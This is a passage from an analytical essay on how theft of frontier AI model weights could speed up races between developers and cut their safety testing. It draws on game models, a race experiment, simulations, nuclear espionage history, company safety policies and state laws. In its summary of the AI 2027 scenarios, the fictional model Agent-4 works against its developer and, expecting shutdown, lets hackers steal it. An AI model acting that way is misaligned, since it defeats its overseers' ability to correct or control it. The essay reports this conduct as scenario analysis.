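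Expecting a theft could also make a leading developer less careful with the model it already has. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, a lead that a theft could end next month has low persistence, so its owner should use it soon. The developer might therefore invest less in building a lead but still hurry to exploit the one it has.

After a theft, the victim cannot get back what it spent on the stolen model, so how fast it builds the next one depends on whether it expects to lose that one too. Suppose the developer that valued winning and losing at 60 and 40 after a theft had put the chance of theft at 80%. Sprinting would have brought a gain of 7.2, less than the cost of 8, so it held back. After the theft, it tightens its security and puts the chance of another theft at 20%. The gain from sprinting rises to 16.8, so the threat of theft no longer deters the developer from sprinting, just as its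 rival has caught up.

This is the logic of the lockdown and sprint described earlier. The participant who proposed that scenario thinks developers will eventually have very strong security and that only the timing is uncertain. In his example, the risk of theft does little to discourage the developer from building the model. If strong security is ready before the theft, the leader keeps a longer lead and a better negotiating position.

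The participant who compared models with warheads does not expect developers ever to achieve strong security. They keep their weights on computers that need internet connections or that thousands of employees can reach. He thinks protecting those computers from a determined state would be an unprecedented achievement, however much developers wanted it. If he is right, a sprint after a theft would be much less attractive, because the thief could steal the next model too.

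### What would have to be true

Theft could slow a race only if thefts stayed frequent and hard to prevent, the leader knew this before deciding how fast to go, and losing became much less frightening. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's safety depends on its lead divided by the follower's enmity. If a theft cuts the lead from 0.3 to 0.1, enmity has to fall from 0.5 to about 0.17 to keep safety the same. The thief would have to mind losing only about a third as much as before, perhaps because it was confident of stealing the winner's model too.

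The participant who devised the scenario of X and Y says he would want more competing AI projects if AI was unlikely to be misaligned, if the main danger was that people would use it to seize power or invade other countries, and if being slightly ahead gave an attacker little advantage. He also thinks theft would matter less if it took an enormous amount of computing power to get from a model that could do nearly all AI research to one that could cause a global catastrophe. In that case, a thief with few chips could not follow quickly.

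Theft would start a sprint only if the thief had enough chips to turn the stolen model into faster research and the victim believed it could protect its next model. The danger is greatest when models can do most AI research, because the weights help the thief most and both sides may think superintelligence is only months away. The theft of an ordinary commercial model years earlier would give both sides much less reason to sprint.

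Even a theft that slowed the race could do harm if the stolen model were misused. Jordan sets misuse aside, but accepts that the case for security is much stronger for anyone who worries mainly about misuse. Another participant in the online discussion pointed out that a thief needs very little computing power to get instructions for a biological weapon from a model that can provide them, and no longer needs the model after that.

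Developers seem to think they can protect their leads. Anthropic's delay in November, partly to improve its security, would make less sense if it expected a rival to steal its next model anyway.

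## What experiments, simulations and past thefts show

No published experiment seems to have let one side steal the other's work partway through a race. The closest is the simplified race game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired players recruited online and analysed the choices of 338 of them.

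### A race game between strangers

Each player played a company racing one other company. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time, then saw each other's choice, progress and accumulated risk. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had taken the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each.

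Players also earned more points in every round by choosing Unsafe. Two Safe players earned 1 point each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If only one player chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6. But players who had chosen Unsafe and then won or tied the race risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in it. The risk was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on their group.

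These rules made a tiny lead very valuable. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 points each. If one of them chose Unsafe just once and no setback occurred, that player would win by half a step and earn 110.4 points, while the other would get 8.6. In the 60% group, the single Unsafe choice carried a 6.7% risk of a setback, so its expected payoff would be about 103 points. Even in the 90% group, it would be about 99.

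From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 58% of the time on average. The figure was 64% in the 10% group and 56% in both other groups. The results did not support the researchers' predictions that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, or that a separate gambling task would show which players took more risks in the race.

The rival's last move was a better guide to what a player would do next. In one of the main analyses, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 70%. The effect was weaker in the analysis that the researchers had planned in advance, which allowed for some pairs being riskier than others throughout. In that analysis, for players who had just played Safe, the odds were about 1.3 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe, and this difference could be due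 to chance.

Falling behind had less effect than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe than those ahead. In the fullest analysis, if level players chose Unsafe half the time, players one step behind would choose it about 57% of the time and players one step ahead about 43%. But leaders who had just played Unsafe did not become more careful. In a simpler analysis of all rounds together, leaders were if anything slightly more likely than followers to choose Unsafe. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so a new experiment would have to confirm them.

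The results suggest that a thief catching up would have a modest direct effect on the victim's safety choices. Losing a one-step lead would raise the victim's chance of Unsafe play from 43% to 50%, and only if both sides had been careful until then. The victim would react more strongly if it saw the thief skip its tests. Sam Altman also reacted to a rival's visible action when he promised to bring releases forward after DeepSeek's R1 appeared.

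The results allow a rough check on the earlier worked example, in which the victim and the thief cut 0.5 and 0.6 of a week of testing for each week the other cut. If Unsafe play stands for dropping tests altogether, the rise from 50% to 70% corresponds to cutting only about 0.2 of a week for each week the other side cuts. If both sides responded that way, they would lose a combined 7.5 weeks of testing after the theft instead of 13.4.

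Real developers might respond more strongly than strangers playing for a few pounds. They might also respond less strongly, because a setback in the game cost players only their own earnings, whereas an AI accident could harm the rival and everyone else. Players could see each other's choices straight away, while a victim may never learn whether the thief tested its copy. Players also gained and lost ground through their own choices, but a developer that has lost its lead to a thief may be angry as well as worried, and may expect the thief to break other rules. A better test would let the follower copy the leader's progress.

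### Theft in the Intelligence Rising games

Players steal from each other in Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the race to build AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Two teams play states, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn, the teams choose policies and divide their research effort, openly or in secret. A facilitator decides what happens, partly by rolling dice. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes the lessons that three facilitators drew from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

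The facilitators recall the theft of model weights or research secrets as one of the most common events in the games, though they give no count. The thefts were often secret, and many victims learned only near the end that they had lost their advantage by not securing their systems. By then, one alliance often had the best AI research and the other the stronger hackers, so a theft on the last turn could change the race quickly.

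Some of these late thefts led to more cyberattacks or military action, and others pushed the two alliances into negotiations. Sometimes neither side responded to the theft, and both deployed their most advanced AI. The facilitator then rolled separately for the safety of each system, and one unsafe system was enough for a bad ending. If each system had a 30% chance of being unsafe, for example, the chance of a bad ending would be 51%, even if neither side had cut any safety work.

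Teams showed little caution at the end of a game whether or not anyone had stolen from them. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to wait, but no team delayed because of imminent safety concerns. Ignorance of the dangers does not explain this, since at least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked on AI development or governance or were training to do so. Players sometimes paused development earlier in the game, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that those games often went better.

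Every team made the same choice, so it is hard to learn much about theft from it. The game may also exaggerate the temptation to deploy, because it ends soon after deployment and players don't face the consequences. But teams playing companies put off safety research until late in the race, and a theft at that point would leave them little time to catch up.

The evidence is also informal. The facilitators helped design the game, decided the outcomes of players' actions and then wrote the paper. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. The rules gave each team a score for its hacking ability, which probably encouraged players to use it. A real government might hesitate longer before attempting a theft that could start a conflict.

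### The thefts in AI 2027 and its sequel

A written scenario can follow the effects of a theft over a longer period than a game can, but its writers decide what everyone does. It can draw attention to a chain of events that nobody had considered, but it is not evidence that the chain is likely.

In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), the fictional Chinese company DeepCent is about six months behind its fictional American rival, OpenBrain, in mid-2026. In February 2027, Chinese spies and hackers take less than two hours to copy the weights of Agent-2, a model that can triple the speed of OpenBrain's work on better training methods. By August, DeepCent has tested and deployed the model and trained it further. DeepCent has fewer chips and still works at half of OpenBrain's pace, but it is now two months behind.

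In September of the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is working against the company. They want to stop using it while they investigate and have an older model design a more trustworthy replacement. The evidence is circumstantial, and opponents of a pause point out that DeepCent is only two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives hears the same argument in October. With a six-month lead, OpenBrain could have investigated for three months and still been ahead. AI 2027 does not treat the short lead as decisive, and has one ending in which OpenBrain keeps racing and another in which it slows down.

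OpenBrain also loses safety-minded staff after the theft. The White House puts its own security personnel into the company, and OpenBrain's defence contract later requires security clearances for everyone who works on its models. OpenBrain sidelines or dismisses some employees who sympathise with AI safety because it fears they might become whistleblowers. A real victim could lose some of its most careful researchers in this way even if its test schedule stayed the same.

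The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, later published a variation called *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). In this version, three American companies are within a month of each other and DeepCent is more than six months behind. DeepCent again steals Agent-2. The American companies accept more security staff, but the theft has little effect on their pace because each was already working as fast as it could for fear of losing to the other two.

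In October DeepCent steals Agent-4 too, and this time nobody at OpenBrain notices. Agent-4, which handles much of the company's security, expects OpenBrain to shut it down and lets the hackers succeed. Later that month the US government orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down, unaware that DeepCent has a copy. Officials know they could lose the race by doing this, but they think they are still ahead. An undetected theft can therefore make a victim more willing to take a precaution that risks its lead, although the precaution doesn't affect the thief's copy.

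In November American intelligence discovers that DeepCent's model is far better than it was two months earlier. The United States has lost its lead for the first time. The president uses emergency powers to move most of OpenBrain's chips to a rival company, Elaris, which then devotes 20% of its computing power to aligning and controlling its models. By comparison, one of the companies that merged into Elaris had raised the share it devoted to safety from 4% to 9% after an accident earlier that year.

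The victim in this story uses the many chips it gains from the merger to speed up and do more safety work at the same time. The author attributes the extra safety work to public anger over unemployment, four hospital deaths caused by an AI system and a leaked memo about Agent-4, rather than to the theft. The author also says that a close race gives companies a reason to move computing power away from safety, but that this made little difference to the plot because OpenBrain used only 3% for alignment in the original scenario.

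The two stories should not count as independent findings, because the same group produced both and *AI 2027* drew on about 25 role-playing exercises of roughly the same kind as Intelligence Rising. In both stories, though, a theft matters most to safety when the victim has a real choice to make, such as whether to shelve its best model.

### The Soviet copy of the American bomb

Historians know what both sides decided, and when, in the Soviet theft of the atomic bomb's design. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, worked on the bomb at Los Alamos as a member of the British team. In 1945 he gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb that the United States later dropped on Nagasaki.

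By 1949 Soviet physicists had designed a bomb that was lighter than the American one and about twice as powerful. But the project's leaders chose to test a close copy of the American bomb first, on August 29, 1949, and did not test the Soviet design until September 1951. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, later explained that they could not risk anything else because relations with the United States were so tense and a successful first test was so important. The scientists also answered to Lavrenty Beria, Stalin's former secret police chief, and had reason to fear punishment if the bomb failed.

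The Soviet leaders were in a great hurry, so they chose the design they knew had worked. A thief might similarly use a stolen AI model with few changes, which would be safer than altering it hastily. However, the bomb test showed whether the weapon worked, and a model can work very well and still have dangerous faults.

Soviet physicists checked what spies had brought them by repeating calculations and measurements, partly because Beria suspected that the Americans or the British had planted false information. An AI thief could similarly worry that the victim had hidden something harmful in the model. In the AI Futures sequel, DeepCent orders caution when it studies Agent-4 in case of American trickery. Such suspicion gives a thief its own reason to test the model, but a thief looking for sabotage might miss faults that the victim had never noticed.

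The Soviet Union also had more time for checking than an AI thief would. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved it one or two years, but it still needed about four years to get from Fuchs's description to a test. It had to find uranium and build reactors to make plutonium, and spies could not supply either. An AI thief that already had enough chips could start using the model at once. And a copy of a 1945 bomb could still destroy a city in 1949, so a few extra months of checking mattered much less to the Soviet Union than they would to a thief whose copy was useful for only seven months.

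### The hydrogen bomb decision

The American response is the better known of the two. On January 31, 1950, President Truman announced that the United States would continue developing the hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful as the atomic bomb. Fuchs had confessed a week earlier, but the timing alone does not show that the two events were connected.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
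| August 29, 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb |
| September 23, 1949 | Truman announces that the test has taken place |
| October 30, 1949 | The US Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers recommend against developing the hydrogen bomb |
| January 24, 1950 | Fuchs confesses to a British investigator |
| January 31, 1950 | Truman announces that work on the hydrogen bomb will continue |
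| February 2, 1950 | British police arrest Fuchs |
| February 24, 1950 | US military chiefs ask for an all-out hydrogen bomb programme |
| March 10, 1950 | Truman makes the programme a matter of the highest urgency and orders planning for production |

The Soviet test started the argument over the hydrogen bomb, which had been going on for almost four months when Fuchs confessed. Truman appears to have learned of the confession only after making his decision. At the final meeting he reportedly asked whether the Russians could build the weapon too, and when his advisers said they could, he replied that the United States had no choice.

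Espionage still contributed to the January decision by bringing the Soviet test forward. Without the stolen design, the test would probably have come in 1950 or 1951. American intelligence had considered mid-1953 the most likely date, so the United States suddenly lost a lead it had expected to keep for several more years. At first, it hardly mattered to Washington whether the Soviet Union had caught up by theft or by its own research.

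The Soviet test is enough to explain why Truman approved the hydrogen bomb programme, but Fuchs's confession helps to explain why he then accelerated it. Fuchs had attended a meeting at Los Alamos in 1946 about how to build the bomb. Once American military planners knew that he was a spy, they had to consider that the Soviet Union might have been working on the weapon for years and might even be ahead. The military chiefs used this fear to argue for an all-out effort, and in March Truman gave the programme the highest urgency.

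The planners overestimated what the Soviet Union had gained. Later calculations showed that the main hydrogen bomb design Fuchs knew about would not work, and American scientists did not find a practical one until 1951. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it knew only that a spy once had access to its plans for the next model.

This case is about how fast to build a weapon, so it offers little direct evidence about how carefully to test one. The closest thing to a safety margin was the scientific advisers' proposal to hold back. They argued that the United States already had enough atomic bombs to deter a Soviet attack, even if the Soviet Union built a hydrogen bomb. Their argument resembles the one that a victim with far more chips has time to keep testing after a theft. Truman did not accept the advisers' argument, but the Soviet test was probably not the only reason for his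 decision, because other events had also alarmed Americans that autumn, including the Communist victory in China.

### What East Germany gained from industrial spying

Unlike the Soviet atomic bomb, a single project with enormous funding, the case studied by Glitz and Meyersson (2020) in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* covers two decades of theft across a whole economy. They measured what East Germany gained from its informants' reports from the West between 1970 and 1989. Their 2017 working paper of the same title gives the number of items as 189,725. They used each item's keywords to match it to an industry, then tested whether industries that received more stolen information later caught up faster with their West German counterparts.

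Those industries did catch up faster. The researchers measured total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. They estimate that without the spying, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower by the end of the Cold War. For example, if East Germany had reached half of the West German level with espionage, it would have reached only about 43% without it. In that case, twenty years of spying would have closed about 12% of the gap.

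The benefit varied widely around this average. In electronics, according to the working paper, the gap in 1989 was 416% and would have been 562% without espionage. Most of the stolen material seems to have been of little use, and a few very valuable items produced much of the benefit. Espionage helped most in industries already close to the West German level, probably because their engineers could understand and use what they received. A leading Chinese AI developer a few months behind its American rivals resembles those industries more than the ones that were far behind.

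East Germany might have sent more spies into industries that were about to grow anyway, so the researchers tested whether the spying itself made the difference. They looked at what happened after productive informants stopped reporting, often for reasons unrelated to East Germany's plans, such as retirement or losing a job. This gave a larger estimate of the benefit, but the increase could be due to chance. They also found that the stolen information did not predict how fast 18 other developed countries caught up with West Germany, which is what one would expect if those countries never saw it.

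The study gives no sign that West Germany hurried. Its industries grew no faster or slower when East German spies took more from them, and the researchers found no evidence that West German counterintelligence concentrated on particular industries in response. But the two countries' companies seldom competed for the same customers, and West Germany never caught most of the informants, so the study is a poor guide to two AI developers competing for the lead.

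East German industries that received more stolen information produced fewer patents, which Glitz and Meyersson take as a sign that espionage partly replaced the country's own research. Patents are an imperfect measure, since a company might not want to patent something based on a stolen design. But the historian Kristie Macrakis, whom they cite, reached a similar conclusion from the intelligence service's files. She argues that the secrecy of espionage conflicted with the openness scientists need, and that East German innovation suffered as the state put more resources into stealing.

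An AI developer that came to depend on stolen models could weaken its own research in the same way. Each stolen copy would then stay useful for longer, leaving more time to test it. But the developer would also have fewer researchers who knew how to build such a model from scratch, and it would need them to fix any faults found in testing.

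## Pledges that one side makes alone

A developer could promise, before any theft, to keep its test schedule whatever its rivals do. In the earlier example, the victim ends up with 4.9 weeks of testing and the thief with 1.7. If the victim kept all 12 of its weeks, the thief would make only its direct cut and test for 6 weeks. Even a promise never to test for less than 8 weeks would leave the thief with 3.6 weeks. But the thief responds to what it expects the victim to do, so if it did not believe the promise, it would still cut its tests to 1.7 weeks.

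The formula from *Racing to the Precipice* gives a stronger argument for such a promise. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, a leader that adjusts to its rival chooses a safety level of only 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If the leader instead commits irrevocably to complete safety, the follower can overtake it by setting its own safety just below 0.9, and the chance of disaster falls to about 10%. The leader loses the race, but its expected payoff is 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45, compared with 0.2 if it had stayed ahead.

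This is an inference from the formula, because the paper does not consider a team that commits itself in advance. With this lead, the promise stops being worthwhile for the leader once enmity exceeds about 0.87. The promise also requires managers to accept that they may lose to whoever stole their model, and the leading developers' safety policies do not go that far.

### Exit clauses in company safety policies

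Anthropic used to come closest to an unconditional pledge. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that, under its old policy, the company had to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reported that the company would no longer have to pause if it believed it was not ahead of its competitors.

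The exact terms are in an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect on July 8. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that help to double the pace of AI progress. The appendix contains two commitments to delay:

- **When Anthropic leads.** If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
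- **When rivals are careful.** If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of the same kind, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any much better protection that a rival adopts at a reasonable cost, but it does not promise to delay while doing so.

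A theft could cancel both of Anthropic's commitments to delay. Once a rival had the model and the chips to run it, Anthropic could hardly claim clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model. The other commitment, which applies when rivals are careful, would not hold either, because a thief that hid its copy could not show that it was handling the copy safely.

The theft would also undermine the developer's safety argument. For highly capable models, Anthropic recommends that developers show that even teams backed by leading states are unlikely to cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. A developer that had just lost its weights to such a team would struggle to show this. The theft would therefore end Anthropic's duty to wait until it had contained the risk, even though the risk had become harder to contain.

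The lead commitment depends on what Anthropic believes, so it would stay in force until Anthropic discovered the theft. But it may rarely apply even without a theft. Anthropic does not say how many months make a lead significant, and by Amodei's account US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic seldom has clear evidence that its rivals are well behind, losing the commitment because of a theft would change little.

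Anthropic (2026) clarified in an April note that it remains free to pause whenever it considers this appropriate, even if the policy does not require it. Its November delay was voluntary, though it still had its lead at the time.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower the safeguards it requires if another developer builds or releases a system with similarly dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

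A thief that trained away a stolen model's refusals could trigger this clause. OpenAI could then easily stay more protective than the thief, because the thief might have no safeguards. The duty to announce the change is probably a better check, since OpenAI would have to explain publicly why it was lowering its standards.

In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind stated that its adoption of the framework's protections might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

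The companies' main reason for these clauses is that one careful developer cannot make the whole industry safe. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the change, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that earlier versions always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts that the company had given many people a different impression.

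The argument has some force after a theft, because a long pause by the victim would not stop the thief from using its copy. However, if the victim invokes an exit clause to lower its safeguards because the thief has none, a third developer may take that as grounds to invoke its own. Safety standards could then fall across the industry even though each developer followed its own policy.

A clause that took time to use would do less damage. For example, a developer could promise to give two months' notice before relaxing its tests, or to wait until an outside reviewer had confirmed how far the thief had caught up. Either promise would keep the schedule in place during the first weeks after a theft, when managers know least and are most likely to assume the worst.

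Anthropic's policy has no such waiting period. The board can approve a revision after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic only has to publish the new version by the day it takes effect. The company revised the policy four times between February's rewrite and July. Other rules would at least make it harder to cut safety work in secret. At least 200 employees see each unredacted risk report, staff can report violations anonymously, and outside reviewers may publish their disagreements.

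### What one developer's restraint achieves

Gan estimates what a one-sided pledge can achieve by modeling a race among three developers. At the start, each spends 50% of its computing power on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. One developer then commits to a lower share, and the others choose their best response.

| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three adopted the lower share | Part of the common rule's benefit achieved by one |
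|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

One of three developers acting alone therefore achieves slightly less than a third of what a common rule would. The 0.06% in the top row is the share that the three would choose together.

Gan finds that a small change by one developer has no effect on the others at these settings, but a large one makes them slow down. With a share of 0.06%, the restrained developer would finish about 49 months after its rivals. Its chance of winning the commercial prize would fall from a third to about 1%, while each rival's would rise to nearly a half. The rivals would then have more to lose in a catastrophe, so they would take fewer risks.

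The rivals also receive most of the benefit. Gan's payoff formula implies that the restrained developer's expected payoff would fall by about a fifth, while each rival's would more than double. With a more moderate pledge, at a research share of 10%, the restrained developer would keep about a 20% chance of winning, and the chance of catastrophe would fall by seven percentage points. The lower risk would make up for the developer's worse odds of winning, so its expected payoff would hardly change. A developer worried about its shareholders could defend that pledge more easily than a near-halt, though the payoff result depends on the high risk that Gan assumes at full speed.

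If there are only two serious competitors, even a little restraint by one slows the other, but if there are four, it could make the others speed up slightly. A pledge by the victim would therefore slow the thief most when no other developer was close to either of them.

A voluntary promise by all three to keep to the common pace would not last either, because each would gain by speeding up as long as the others kept their word.

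Gan's figures concern the speed of capability research, not the length of tests. A victim could keep a promise to test for 12 weeks while training its next model as fast as possible. Keeping that promise would set the victim back less than slowing its research would, but the thief would still have to worry about how soon the next model would arrive.

### The White House Accord

The most prominent recent pledge is collective, but each company must keep it voluntarily. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

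- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including the risk that they will break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent auditor or evaluator checks the controls from outside.
- An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and oversees the repairs.

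The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The two-page accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though the signers accept that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

The signers think the accord will help people trust AI. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Basu (2026) was more critical in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizing the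 terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because it leaves each company free to choose its speed and does not reduce what each gains from going faster. The audits could lower the risk by making companies do more safety work. If every developer in the three-way race raised the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%, although the developers would offset some of the improvement by raising their research share to 75%. With the same 25% safety share and a common limit on speed, the chance would be about 4%.

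Audits might also make safety research more productive. If productivity rose by 25% and the developers kept to their old speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63%. But the developers would go faster because the risk was lower, so the chance would fall only to 66%.

Gan does not measure how well the audits would work, and after a theft they could matter more than these figures suggest. An outside auditor is well placed to notice that managers have cancelled tests, and a board committee could ask why. But the accord does not require companies to publish audit results, sets no penalties, and does not specify how much testing is enough. A company whose model was stolen could cut its tests from 12 weeks to 5 without having to leave the accord, because all four layers would still be in place.

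The six companies could use their regular meetings to agree on a minimum testing period. Such an agreement among competitors might raise antitrust questions, though Gan thinks regulators can distinguish safety and pacing standards from agreements on prices or output. A shared minimum would help if one signer stole from another, but it would not bind a foreign thief, since all six companies are American.

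### Laws that bind the victim

A law that requires testing applies whatever rivals do. After a theft, managers who wanted to skip a required test would have to break the law or persuade a legislature to change it. The law would also make their promise to test easier to believe, because a thief could read the penalties in it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state can therefore enforce a pledge that was previously voluntary, but only as the developer wrote it, including any exit clause. The developer may also revise its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law sets no minimum testing period.

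SB 53 also does not require developers to report every theft. As enacted in California in 2025, the law counts unauthorised copying of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a rival copied a model and quietly used it for research, the developer would not have to report the theft under that definition.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that developers in New York will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The bill New York's legislature first passed in June 2025 covered thefts of weights that gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt. The governor then negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's. Any state that uses California's definition will also leave most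 thefts unreported.

Illinois's law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits, which start in 2028, might reveal that a developer had cut its tests after a theft, but perhaps not until a year later, when the stolen copy would have lost most of its advantage. The New York and Illinois laws, like California's, rely on frameworks that developers write themselves, so the length of testing depends largely on what each developer has promised.

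The European Union comes closest to requiring victims to report a theft. Developers that sign its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to submit an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days. Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents and protect those models adequately. Signatories also agree to give evaluators enough time, though a developer in a hurry could interpret "enough" loosely.

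Prompt reporting would let others learn sooner that a thief had the model. It would not protect the victim's tests, and it might bring forward the government lockdown and sprint described earlier. A legal minimum testing period would do more, but it would bind only the victim if the thief used its copy privately in another country. A thief that sold the model in California or Europe could come under the same rules, which gives it another reason to keep the model to itself.

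### Whether a state can promise restraint

A state can also try to make its rivals less afraid of losing. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines whether the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. "Restraint" here means this promise, which would not require the United States to slow development.

The promise could still affect testing, because a thief that fears for its survival has a strong reason to hurry. Patell and Guest note that this fear might make foreign governments develop and deploy AI more recklessly to keep up. A less fearful thief would also have lower enmity, so the same lead could allow more safety.

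The promise is hard to believe because it concerns a time when the United States might be far more powerful. Suppose an aggressive government would gain 100 by dominating its rivals and lose 10 by breaking its word. It would make the promise, wait until it was strong enough and then break it. A peaceful government would make the same promise, so rivals would learn little from hearing it. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem.

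A government usually makes a promise more credible by ensuring that it will be worse off if it breaks it. For example, it can make the promise publicly, so that voters and other countries will punish it for going back on its word. That may not work here, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States seemed to benefit. Other countries could retaliate only in later dealings, which would matter less to a government that dominated those countries.

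Intentions can also change. Elections replace the people who made the promise, and those who remain may become more aggressive as they get closer to dominance. Even officials who sincerely promised restraint might change their minds after learning that the country they had reassured had stolen an American model.

Patell and Guest therefore also consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, which would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten its rivals' survival. One measure they discuss is writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern how AI models behave. A thief would be unusually well placed to check this, because it could test whether the stolen model refused to help attack its country. But the thief could not test the next model, or be sure that the US military used the same version.

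They are more hopeful about promises made under realistic conditions, in which rivals are unsure whether AI can bring dominance, whether the United States will achieve it, and whether the United States would want to use that dominance against them. A promise might then only need to make a rival somewhat less afraid, and only until the rival caught up, which could be soon if it had just stolen the leading model.

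A promise by an American company might not reassure a foreign government. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing program built by Google DeepMind, as a sign of American state power. A Chinese thief might similarly judge a US company's testing pledge by what it expected Washington to do. The company might keep the pledge while it was free to, but the thief would have to consider whether the government would order the company to speed up.

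### Why the thief cannot pledge openly

The thief could calm the victim by promising to test the stolen model before using it, but it could not name the model without admitting the theft. Admitting it could bring sanctions, prosecutions or retaliation, and would prompt the victim to look for the breach. China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had even distilled American models, so an open confession to stealing one seems very unlikely.

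The effect of a pledge depends on whether the victim already knows about the theft. In the worked example, if the thief kept the theft secret, it would test for 6 weeks and the victim for 12, a total of 18. Suppose the thief instead confessed, promised to run its full 8 weeks of tests, and kept that promise. Even if the victim believed the promise, learning of the theft would lead it to cut its own tests by 4 weeks, to 8, and the total would fall to 16. If the victim did not believe the promise, it would cut its tests to 4.9 weeks, and the total would be 12.9.

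Once the victim has discovered the theft, a believable pledge becomes much more valuable. With one, the two sides would again test for a combined 16 weeks, compared with 6.6 without it. The thief would also lose less by admitting the theft, although it might still want to deny it to other governments and its own public.

The thief could instead announce a general policy, such as testing every model for two months before any internal or public use. This would cover the stolen copy without mentioning it. But the victim could not tell whether the thief was applying the policy to a model that the thief denied having. Publishing such a policy soon after the theft might also arouse suspicion.

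A private message through diplomats or intelligence officers would be easier to deny than a public pledge. The thief could promise to limit "any advanced model" to low-risk work without explaining where the model came from. The victim's officials would have to decide whether to believe a government that had just stolen from their country. They would also have to decide whether to tell the developer, whose managers would be setting the test schedule. The officials would have more reason to believe the promise if they could check how the thief was using its chips.

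## Verified agreements between victim and thief

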